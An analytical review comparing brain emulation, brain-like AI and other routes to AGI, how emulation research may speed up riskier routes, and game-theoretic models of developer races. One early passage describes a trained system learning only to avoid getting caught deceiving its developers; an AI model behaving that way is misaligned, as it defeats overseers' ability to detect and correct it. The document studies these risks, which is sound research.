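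Bostrom's opposing point, that a brain-like system would be messier than one built from scratch, is much weaker now that developers train their leading systems instead of designing them piece by piece. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* also reports an argument that proofs will probably be hard to obtain for any type of AGI. The left-hand end of Eth's curve may therefore be lower than he drew it. Brain-like AI could then be about as safe as its main competitor, or safer, even if it is no safer than he assumed.

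But knowledge of human drives helps only if the system has human drives. Byrnes, whose work is sometimes taken as support for the brain-like route, expects "radically nonhuman motivations" by default. In June 2026 he revised his introduction to brain-like AI to make clear that he regards it as a threat to prepare for, and compared himself to someone who works on earthquake safety. He thinks brain-like AI would be far more ambitious and ruthless than language models, which he describes as mostly nice and sometimes weird.

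Byrnes thinks a large part of the brain learns from experience, while a smaller, mostly hard-wired part supplies basic drives such as hunger and the wish for company. Developers could copy the learning part and replace the drives with a reward signal of their own. The system would then reason as people do but pursue a goal that no person has. Byrnes counts a system as brain-like even if its developers reinvented the brain's methods without studying neuroscience. For him, the most important feature is a kind of reinforcement learning in which a system builds a model of the world, uses it to plan, and learns to judge how well its plans are likely to turn out. On this broad definition, he puts the chance that AGI will eventually be brain-like at well over half.

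Designing better motives is difficult because the system forms its own concepts as it learns. Its model of the world might contain millions of unlabelled entries, so a developer can't simply find the one for honesty and connect it to the reward. Correcting bad behaviour may not work either. If developers penalize the system whenever they catch it deceiving them, it may learn to dislike deception, or only to dislike getting caught. Both lessons would produce the same good behaviour for as long as the developers could check.

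Byrnes thinks people might solve these problems, and much of his research concerns how the brain produces social instincts, which developers might one day build into an AI. In his view, Bostrom's ranking therefore still holds for brain-like AI with carelessly chosen drives, but a version with well-designed drives could be much safer. This makes the order in which researchers make discoveries very important. Byrnes believes that the details of how the cortex learns would help enormously with building AGI and only slightly with making it safe, and that nearly everyone in computational neuroscience and machine learning is trying to find those details.

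## Whether work on the safer route speeds up the shortcut

Byrnes's worry about the order of discoveries also applies to brain emulation. To make a faithful copy of a person, researchers have to measure brains and work out how neurons behave, and developers of brain-like AI can use the results. How much harm this does depends on what the researchers discover, and on whether it helps brain-like AI more than it helps emulation.

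### Inputs that the two routes share

Salamon's three inputs to emulation (computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) also speed up brain-like AI, but not necessarily by the same amount.

More hardware probably favours emulation over brain-like AI. Eth points out that an emulation has to simulate many details that brain-like AI can leave out, so developers with modest hardware might manage brain-like AI but not an emulation. More hardware would remove that disadvantage, but it would also make brute-force methods easier, so it doesn't clearly reduce the overall danger. Salamon thought the supply of hardware would be hard to influence.

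How much brain imaging helps brain-like AI depends largely on what researchers image. An emulation requires the wiring of an entire brain, whereas someone looking for general principles may learn enough from a small sample. A faster machine for scanning whole brains should therefore help emulation more than it helps brain-like AI. Salamon noted that some efforts to automate brain imaging had already succeeded.

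Spillover is likely to be largest in computational neuroscience. Salamon saw this field as the likely bottleneck for emulation, but it may be the bottleneck for brain-like AI too. Emulation depends on detail and brain-like AI on concepts, so in theory they need different knowledge. But a funder can't easily fund one kind without the other, because a scientist who models a synapse precisely enough to reproduce its behaviour may well notice what the behaviour is for.

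Progress in AI also helps emulation. Eth observes that better AI software and hardware speed up neuroscience, and the Google program that reduces the proofreading of brain maps is an example. Once emulations exist, they could make brain-like AI easier to build, because the two are so similar. Eth hopes that clever emulations would see the danger and wait.

According to Eth, Bostrom concluded from these links that even someone who thinks emulation is safer than AI built from scratch might do better to promote AI built from scratch, because promoting emulation could lead to brain-like AI first.

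### Why partial success might be worse than none

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum builds on this concern to argue that emulation research is harmful by default because of what researchers would produce on the way to an emulation. The author still likes the goal. They think other AI will otherwise probably kill everyone, and that an emulated person could increase their own intelligence and then perhaps prevent this.

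Researchers working toward whole brain emulation would produce partial emulations along the way. The post defines these broadly, counting even an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, or the tools and knowledge for making one. A partial emulation need not speak, think or learn. Some of the brain's many parts and processes are much easier to image or model than others, so researchers will master them at different times. The post describes a hypothetical project that would skip this dangerous stage by spending 95% of its effort building a scanner, learning nothing about the brain in that time, and then getting all the data at once. Nobody has a plausible plan for such a project.

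The fruit fly is an example of partial brain emulation. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, demonstrated a software copy of a fly's brain that makes a simulated body walk and groom. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the copy has 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses, but it can't form a memory because it has no rules for changing its connections. In September researchers released a map of a male fly's whole nervous system, which people can run at home. These results support the claim that partial emulations come first and that outsiders can get hold of them. They provide little evidence about danger, since a fly that can't learn gives an AI developer almost nothing to use.

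The danger the post describes comes from more advanced results. AI companies employ people to turn ideas about intelligence into working systems, so they would probably find uses for a partial emulation before emulation researchers could complete a whole one. One company, Flourish, already hopes to find the brain's core algorithm. Such companies could use what made the emulation capable without including what would have made it humane.

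The author thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem is worse than solving none of it, because an emulation might become useful to AI developers after matching a person in only a few respects, but it has to match in a great many before anyone can count on it to have human values. A research programme that makes progress is therefore far more likely to end up in the harmful range than to get beyond it. Suppose complete success would do five times as much good as partial success would do harm. The programme would then be worth starting only if its chance of succeeding completely, once it had made serious progress, was better than one in six.

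The author sees a precedent in AI safety research. Some safety researchers worked openly on the ideas behind AGI and, in the author's view, sped it up without making it safe. Others avoided those ideas and didn't learn enough to solve the problem. The author expects emulation researchers to face the same choice, because any understanding deep enough to complete the project would be useful to competitors first.

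The historical evidence is weaker. The author concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and says this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. That may be right, but it is hard to test, since the record would look the same if studying the brain had little to offer AI developers.

One reader of the post objected that researchers could practise by emulating flies, mice and small primates, since an emulated mouse would never become superintelligent however long it ran. The author replied that another developer could take the emulated mouse's cortex, multiply it and train the enlarged network. Nobody has tried this, so it is unclear whether the added size and training would be enough for superintelligence.

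The same reader doubted that leaks matter when AI companies are improving their systems so quickly without help from neuroscience. The author replied that people want an emulation because it could do something decisive that existing AI can't. If so, researchers must have put that ability into a computer at some point before the emulation was complete, and others could take it then. This argument works if people value emulations for their ability, but it works less well if they want an emulation because they could trust it, since a trustworthy mind could be valuable even if it did nothing that other AI couldn't already do.

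### Secrecy, pure copying and machine learning

Emulation researchers could try to avoid the harmful range by working in secret, with a single large, well-funded project that published nothing until it had emulated a complete person. The forum post calls this implausible. Staff change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and rivals may learn a lot just from hearing that a method works. The secret would also have to last a long time, since the first human emulation is more than twenty years away even on Schons's optimistic schedule.

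Another idea is to copy the brain without understanding it. Engineers with a scanner that recorded every atom could in principle simulate the atoms without ever learning how the brain thinks. If the simulation failed, they could close the project and release nothing. But no such scanner exists, and a real project would have to test its methods on small pieces of brain, simplify its models and guess at missing data. Even a perfect copying machine could copy a small piece of cortex for somebody else. Byrnes adds that copying without understanding would be hopelessly inefficient. He writes that the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed if it had to simulate a chip transistor by transistor.

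Researchers might also leave out the slow changes by which brains learn, on the theory that these are what AI developers would most like to steal. The copy would then behave like the person for perhaps thirty seconds, which the author thinks would make it about as useful as a current language model. One reader suggested running many short-lived copies that divide up a problem and share their work. The author was very doubtful that this would achieve much with copies that last two minutes, but thought it began to look plausible at five or ten hours. A copy that stays accurate for hours needs many of the slow changes, so making the copies more useful would also bring back the danger.

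Most practical proposals rely on machine learning to fill the gaps. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a talk by Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome on the prospect of uploading a human brain within five years. He suggested that transformers, the networks behind language models, could learn the brain's structure, and that versions with unlimited memory for past input might capture how it changes. One group at the workshop planned to test whether machine learning could recover what a network does from a scan that missed some of the information.

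Researchers who don't know how a group of neurons learns can train an artificial substitute until the whole system performs well. The forum post objects that many substitutes will perform well without learning as a person does. The emulation might behave like the original for half a minute and then diverge as the substitutes took effect, and the researchers would have shown everyone how to turn an incomplete copy of a brain into a more capable and less human AI. Emulation researchers will find it difficult to avoid training substitutes, because recordings from living human brains are too sparse to show directly how the neurons learn. The faster a project hopes to finish, the more substitutes it will have to train.

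### What a map of the brain gives away

Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, opened its March 2019 workshop by warning that emulation research might reveal insights leading to a superintelligence that nobody would otherwise have built. But after discussing the question, he and Sandberg concluded that the findings might not help AI research much. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) gives a reason. Emulation requires reproducing the low-level workings of neurons, which researchers can do without discovering the algorithms those workings carry out. In 2023, the organizers of the Foresight Institute workshop reported that there was still no consensus on the question.

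This reassurance depends on copying the brain without understanding it, which is impractical according to both Byrnes and the forum post. Wiley allows that neuroscience could uncover the brain's algorithms and speed up AI, but he is more hopeful about work that concentrates on copying. Whether emulation research speeds up the shortcut may therefore depend on the kind of research.

Byrnes makes that case for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. In his account, the cortex belongs to the part of the brain that learns. Its structure is fairly uniform, and its wiring mostly records what an animal has learned. Trying to work out how the cortex learns from a complete map of it would be like trying to guess how a language model was trained from the numbers inside the finished model. Scientists have also published so many studies of the cortex that a larger map would probably add little.

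By contrast, Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply the basic drives, as a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers carefully characterize about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, three thousand would take three centuries. A wiring diagram would show which groups are worth studying, though it wouldn't explain what they do. Byrnes hopes the diagram would help people find the source of compassion before anyone works out how the cortex learns.

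A complete map could also narrow brain-like AI's lead over emulation. Byrnes expects people to understand the brain well enough to build brain-like AI before they can emulate anybody. But if they already had human wiring diagrams, emulation might follow soon afterwards, and with very good secrecy and some luck, its developers might have a few years to themselves. He was cautious about this because a wiring diagram leaves out a lot, including brain cells other than neurons and chemical signals that don't pass through synapses. In 2023 he supported Eon's plan to map brains but was much less confident in its plan to simulate them, and the fly's missing memory fits that assessment.

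Byrnes and the forum post agree that a project aimed at complete human emulation would probably do harm. They disagree only about brain maps. The post accepts only weakly that mapping is safe and warns that a published map could make partial emulations easier to build. This disagreement stems from a difference over how much lost time is acceptable. The post argues for delaying AGI as long as possible and opposes research that noticeably weakens the protection people get from not knowing how the brain works. Byrnes also wants more time, but he would accept a small chance of speeding up AGI in return for knowledge that could make it safe. His case for connectomics is fairly strong if his account of the cortex is right, but it would be much weaker if a detailed map revealed the learning rules.

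### Eth's case for nanoscale probes

Eth reaches a similar conclusion about nanoscale probes, which he thinks emulation will probably need but brain-like AI may not. Better probes would therefore help emulation catch up. If neuroscience advanced without them, brain-like AI would gain the advantage.

One complication is that probes would also help brain-like AI arrive before AI built from scratch. Eth answers that the same amount of help matters more when two technologies would otherwise arrive at about the same time. That may be true of emulation and brain-like AI because they have so much in common, whereas AI built from scratch could come much earlier or much later.

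Suppose brain-like AI would, without the probes, arrive two years before emulation and fifteen years before AI built from scratch. Suppose the probes would speed up emulation by three years relative to brain-like AI, and brain-like AI by three years relative to AI built from scratch. Emulation would then arrive first, one year before brain-like AI. If AI built from scratch had instead been fifteen years ahead of brain-like AI, it would still arrive first by a wide margin. The probes don't cause brain-like AI to arrive first in either case.

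The second case is closer to the situation in 2026, so probes may not change which route comes first. Probes would matter more if language models stopped improving well short of AGI. Eth also argues that an extra researcher can make more difference working on probes than on neuroscience generally, because far fewer people work on probes.

His argument is less convincing beside Byrnes's. A wiring diagram shows the brain at a single moment, while probes would let scientists watch synapses change as an animal learns. Emulation needs that information, but it is also the most direct evidence possible of how the cortex learns, which Byrnes would like people to discover as late as possible. Developers of brain-like AI may not need probes to succeed, but they could still gain a great deal from them.

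### The estimate of one day

Only the 2026 memo on emulation quantifies the spillover. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI exists would bring AGI forward by about a day.

The calculation in the memo's appendix multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience (3% in the central case) by the $100 million investment as a fraction of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience, which the memo puts at 7%. The result is 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days, with low and high cases of 0.2 and 4 days. The length of time until AGI cancels out, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more AI progress to contribute to but makes $100 million a smaller part of all the neuroscience done by then. One heading in the appendix nevertheless labels the result as days per year of waiting, which would make the central estimate eight days for a ten-year wait.

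The memo's appendix, prepared with help from Claude, describes its figures as rough. The 3% comes partly from a list of major advances in deep learning. Neuroscience influenced perhaps 20% of these advances over the field's whole history, on a generous count, but only about 5% of those from the past fifteen years and almost none from the last five. An estimate based on spending gives a share of 2% or less. The memo gives zero as the single most likely value.

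The spending figures are inconsistent. The calculation assumes that relevant neuroscience receives $1–2 billion a year, but the same appendix also gives $2–4 billion, and the main text puts all basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion. Using the lowest figure raises the estimated delay to 2.2 days, and using the highest lowers it to about a quarter of a day. All of these delays are trivial, so the conclusion doesn't change.

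A more serious problem is that the method treats every dollar spent on neuroscience as equally useful to AI. The forum post disputes this, arguing that ordinary neuroscience should produce few dangerous results while emulation research aims at them directly. If a dollar of emulation research were ten times as useful to AI developers as an average dollar of neuroscience, the central estimate would be about eight days.

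A small average speed-up can also hide a small chance of a large one. The memo considers a case where AI developers get stuck and neuroscientists find the missing idea. It gives this a 20% chance per decade and assumes the idea would save five years, which it calls generous. A $100 million programme would make up roughly 1/140 of that decade's neuroscience, and so would have about a 1-in-700 chance of producing the breakthrough. The average speed-up is 2.6 days, but the programme would almost certainly make no difference, and otherwise AGI would come five years early.

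The size of the programme matters too, because nobody expects to emulate a person for $100 million. If the central estimate grew in proportion to spending, a $30 billion project would bring AGI forward by seven to eight months. This extrapolation is very rough, since funding on that scale would change the whole field, but it shows that a complete emulation programme isn't necessarily harmless just because a small grant has a tiny effect.

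The memo also allows a tentative answer to Salamon's question about which route gains more. It estimates that the same $100 million would shorten the wait between AGI and the first human emulation by up to 0.3 months, or about nine days, while bringing AGI forward by less than one day. On these figures the money speeds up the safer route more, but emulation still arrives many months after AGI.

### How much spillover is too much?

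Spillover outweighs the benefit of promoting emulation if the work raises the overall risk of catastrophe. That risk is the sum, across all routes, of each route's chance of coming first multiplied by the risk of catastrophe if it does. The numbers below are illustrative. The risk is 10% for emulation, 30% for AI built from scratch and 50% for brain-like AI, in line with Eth's ranking. Two research programmes each add two percentage points to emulation's chance of coming first, but one also adds four points to brain-like AI's chance, while the other adds only one. All these points are taken from the chance that AI built from scratch comes first.

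| Route | Risk if first | Chance of coming first with no programme | With large spillover | With small spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 10% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| AI built from scratch | 30% | 85% | 79% | 82% |
| Brain-like AI | 50% | 10% | 14% | 11% |
| **Total risk** | | **31.0%** | **31.4%** | **30.8%** |

Large spillover raises the total risk by 0.4 points, even though emulation becomes more likely to come first. Small spillover lowers the risk by 0.2 points. The starting chances don't affect these differences. Each point of probability that moves from AI built from scratch to emulation removes 0.2 points of risk, and each point that moves to brain-like AI adds 0.2, so the programme reduces the total risk as long as emulation gains more than brain-like AI.

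Eth's condition that brain-like AI must become no likelier to come first is therefore stricter than it has to be. Here the total risk falls even when brain-like AI becomes slightly likelier to come first. A programme would reduce the risk most if the probability it added to emulation came from brain-like AI, as Eth hopes it would with nanoscale probes. Moving two points from brain-like AI to emulation would cut the total risk by 0.8 points.

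The break-even point depends heavily on the risk assigned to AI built from scratch. If that risk were 40% instead of 30%, brain-like AI could gain up to three times as much as emulation before the programme did harm, and the programme with large spillover would reduce the total risk by 0.2 points. At 20%, brain-like AI could gain only a third as much as emulation. Someone who thinks today's language models are nearly as dangerous as brain-like AI therefore has much less reason to worry about this kind of spillover than someone who thinks they are nearly as safe as an emulation.

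The sum leaves out the preparation time lost when AGI comes sooner. If each lost year added one point to the risk on every route, losing the memo's one day would add less than 0.003 points. A breakthrough that brought AGI forward by five years would add five points, over ten times as much as the large spillover in the table.

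## Why less careful developers may win a race

A dangerous route can come first only if a developer takes it, and there are three reasons to expect that one will. Developers who don't care about safety may prefer the fast route from the start, competition may make careful developers careless, and where many developers can act alone, the least cautious may decide for everyone. People often call all three "race dynamics", but they have different causes and remedies.

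### Selection, pressure and the unilateralist's curse

Selection is the simplest of these mechanisms. If ignoring safety saves time, developers who ignore it will tend to finish first, even if no developer reacts to the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this claim about AGI, which it describes as faster and easier to build without regard for safety. Suppose nine careful developers need fifteen years on a safe route and one careless developer needs ten years on a shortcut. The careless developer wins, however well the other nine behave. Selection requires only that developers differ in how careful they are and that the shortcut is quicker.

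Competitive pressure can make developers less careful even when they all start out with the same values. A developer with a rival close behind gives up some safety to stay ahead, and the rival does the same. The *Triple Risk* paper warns that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they think falling behind would be worse.

The third mechanism doesn't require carelessness or competition. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some step alone, and each estimates its value with some random error. If the step is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if the true value is −1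 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single person would take the step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person takes it rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

One of their examples is the American magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff worked out how the hydrogen bomb works and published it in the late 1970s, believing that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Four governments are thought to have known the secret, and each had kept it. Clune similarly published his search method for general AI knowing that very intelligent people disagreed with the decision.

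To counteract the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should demand stronger evidence before they act, and that this standard should rise with the number of people. The formula probably overstates the problem for AI, because it treats errors as independent, and developers read much of the same research. If ten developers share most of their evidence, the chance that at least one of them errs is lower than if their errors were independent, although they may all make the same mistake.

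A policy that works against one mechanism can fail against another. If companies agreed to share the profits from AGI, they would have less reason to cut safety in order to win, but the agreement would not stop a developer from taking a shortcut it believed was safe.

### How a close rival makes a leader careless

The best-known model of pressure is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first AI, and the model has five quantities:

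- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team draws it at random from between 0 and μ.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- The number of teams is *n*.
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- The range μ measures how much skill counts against risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, and a team gains a lot by cutting safety.

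A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If it does so by the smallest possible margin, its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would do better by undercutting it. The leader's equilibrium safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

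At full enmity, a leader with a small lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. A leader with a large lead of 0.8 chooses 0.8, which lowers the chance to 20%. Halving the enmity doubles the first leader's safety level to 0.2 and makes the second case completely safe.

In this equilibrium, the most capable team still wins, and all the teams have the same attitude to risk. The model therefore explains why a winner may be careless, but not why a careless developer would beat a careful one.

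Adding more teams usually raises the chance of disaster. The chances below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

The top row shows the effect of the number of teams most clearly. If a team that knows nothing about capabilities cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 0.05. The cut also adds 0.1 to the chance of disaster if that team wins. With two teams, it would have won half the time anyway, so the expected increase in the chance of disaster is 0.05 and the cut gains it nothing. With five teams, it would have won a fifth of the time, so the expected increase is only 0.02. A team has little reason to worry about the safety of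 an AI it will probably never build. When capabilities are public, adding teams also reduces the average gap between the top two, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger because a leader who sees that a rival is close has reason to take more risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team rarely wins unless all the others are weak too. For the same reason, adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of skill, at 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because at least one of the five will probably be strong.

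Companies could relieve the pressure by pledging to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge by every company to the model. Losing the race is then less bad, which works like lower enmity. Suppose that enmity is 1, the companies pledge 90% of the prize, and they consider the money going to good causes 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity drops to about 0.16, and a leader with a lead of 0.1 raises its safety from 0.1 to 0.64. A pledge of 50% would raise it only to 0.16.

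### When unsafe development spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which careless developers overtake careful ones. Developers must take a certain number of steps to reach a final prize. A safe developer takes one step per round and pays for its precautions. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves *s* times as fast, where *s* is greater than 1, but runs a risk, *p*, of a setback that wipes out its gains.

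These developers form a population in which each one tends to copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium. Some always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

If the prize is close and much larger than the income earned along the way, the result depends almost entirely on speed. Two unsafe developers share the prize *s* times sooner than two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, so they are worse off than two safe developers when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe play is worth copying at much higher risks, and safe play spreads only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

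If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and leaves the developers better off. Between 33% and 78%, it still spreads, even though they would all do better if they all developed safely. Above 78%, the risk deters them. More competitors raise the upper threshold, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

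When AGI is far away, steady income matters more than winning the race, and safe development usually dominates. Unsafe development then persists only if both the risk of a setback and the chance of getting caught are low. A developer who expects AGI in three years therefore faces different incentives from one who expects it in thirty, even if their products and precautions are identical.

Han and colleagues measure what is best for the group by the developers' average payoff. This measure leaves out harm to people outside the race, so their finding that speed is sometimes best for everyone applies only to the developers.

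### When rivals might slow down together

Some developers in the 2019 model play safe when a rival does, but they only copy the rival's last move and don't plan ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and each considers how the other will respond. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms, including the one behind, risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

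The outcome depends on how large the hazard is relative to two cutoffs. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks as its rival's capability grows. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the growth each firm would give up if both slowed to the pace of safety knowledge. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth a firm would give up by slowing alone. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is the only stable outcome among those in which firms respond to the current state of the race. Above 1, mutual restraint is stable and racing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are possible, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

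When one firm is behind, restraint means that the laggard develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it. The laggard adds no danger until then, because the danger comes only from the most advanced system. The leader will wait only if safety knowledge isn't too far behind. Otherwise, the leader does better to keep racing and protect its lead.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Suppose a firm's new capabilities stay secret for six months and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that abandons the pace of safety for full speed can then build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can't start again once they stop. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, neither may ever stop. If each has too little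 trust that its rival is rational enough to stop, disaster is certain.

Information about rivals is therefore harmful in the 2013 model and mostly helpful in this one. Armstrong's teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them more afraid of losing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so a firm that expects to be caught has less to gain from speeding up. The assumption that firms can respond to each other seems closer to an industry in which companies release new models every few months.

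Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives rough estimates of how competition affects the speed and risk of AI development. In these estimates, three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best speed for the three together, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6%. With two competing companies the chance is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%. Gan took the 75% as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between the estimates are more informative than the exact percentages.

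A racing company won't accept another month of delay unless that month removes 33 times as much hazard as a common rule would require. Most of this gap comes from competition for the commercial prize. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, and much of the benefit is lost.

These models assume that every firm has the same correct estimate of the hazard, but real developers disagree about it. A firm that thinks the hazard is low will race when its rival would prefer to hold back, and monitoring will not change its mind. The unilateralist's curse adds to the pressure, because the most optimistic firm sets the pace for the others.

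### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. In the experiment, registered in 2024, 471 people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

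Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 90% maximum had a 45% chance of losing everything. In total, 340 recruits finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

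The researchers had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They didn't. The difference was about 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. People's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either. A 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations. (A figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the tables agree that unsafe play was commoner at 10%.)

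The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had. In the fullest statistical model, for a player who had chosen Safe in the last round and was at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, *p* = 0.048). Without adjusting for players' first choices, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate was small and in the opposite direction.

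Fear of falling behind may not be the only reason players who were behind chose Unsafe. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so someone well behind could choose Unsafe and collect the extra points without risk unless they caught up. An AI catastrophe would also harm the developer who came second. The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much competition increased unsafe play. It is decent evidence that people imitate an unsafe rival, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

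In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven versions of language models play the same game and extended it to up to five players. The models followed no common strategy, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and presenting the game differently could change their choices. Their play is therefore poor evidence about how companies, or AI agents working for them, would behave.

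### Choosing a route instead of a level of safety

All these models assume that developers follow a single route and adjust their safety or speed along it. A developer reduces safety a little when a rival gets close and could restore it later. The models describe cutting corners well, but they fit shortcuts less well because a developer either takes a shortcut or doesn't, and can't easily go back.

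A small change to the 2013 model shows the difference. Suppose the leader and a rival can each take a safer route, with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or a shortcut, with a 50% chance. If the shortcut saves less time than the leader's lead, the rival can't win by taking it, and both can stay on the safer route. If it saves more, the rival can win by switching, for an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.9(1 − *e*) for staying, where *e* is its enmity. Staying is worth 0.63 at an enmity of 0.3, so the rival stays, but only 0.36 at an enmity of 0.6, so it switches. A leader that expects the rival to switch does better by switching too, because it keeps its lead and gets 0.5 instead of 0.2.

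If developers can adjust safety gradually, each small gain by a rival reduces safety a little. If they must choose between a safer route and a shortcut, a rival can gain ground for years without affecting the risk of disaster. The risk then jumps from 10% to 50% once the shortcut is enough to put the rival in front.

A lead therefore protects the safer route only if it is longer than the time the shortcut saves. This condition is hard to meet for brain emulation. Even on Schons's optimistic schedule, a developer of emulations could be far more skilled than its rivals and still lose by a decade.

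A shortcut would also give unsafe developers a larger speed advantage in the model by Han and colleagues. Developers who only skip precautions might be 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. A shortcut that takes ten years where the safer route takes thirty is three times as fast, and in the model unsafe play then spreads at any risk below 89%. The model's assumption that developers copy each other is less realistic for routes than for precautions, though, because changing routes can take years.

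Developers can't switch routes quickly, so they must choose before they know which route is faster or how dangerous it is. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to their no-information case because nobody knew which routes were likely to work. Ignorance makes the race in their model safer, but it worsens the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, doubling the size of the errors raises the chance that at least one of four developers wrongly approves a harmful step from 50% to 77%.

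Using the dial also means assuming that a developer can increase safety by slowing down. Safety knowledge, in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, might advance more slowly on a shortcut whose developers lack the necessary understanding. If *g* is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs in the example rise from 0.5 and 1 to 0.9 and 1.8. When the hazard is constant, a risk high enough to rule out a permanent race on the slower route might not rule one out on the shortcut.

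These models mostly leave out spillover. In the 2013 model, nothing a team does can add to a rival's capability. If a careful leader's publications helped the second team, a lead of 0.8 might shrink to 0.5, and at full enmity the leader's safety would fall by the same amount. Gan considers developers who publish all their findings at once, and concludes that they would slow down because nobody could get ahead. But that result requires everyone to share everything and work on the same frontier. When discoveries made on a safer route mainly help developers taking a shortcut, the careful developer loses ground and the race continues.

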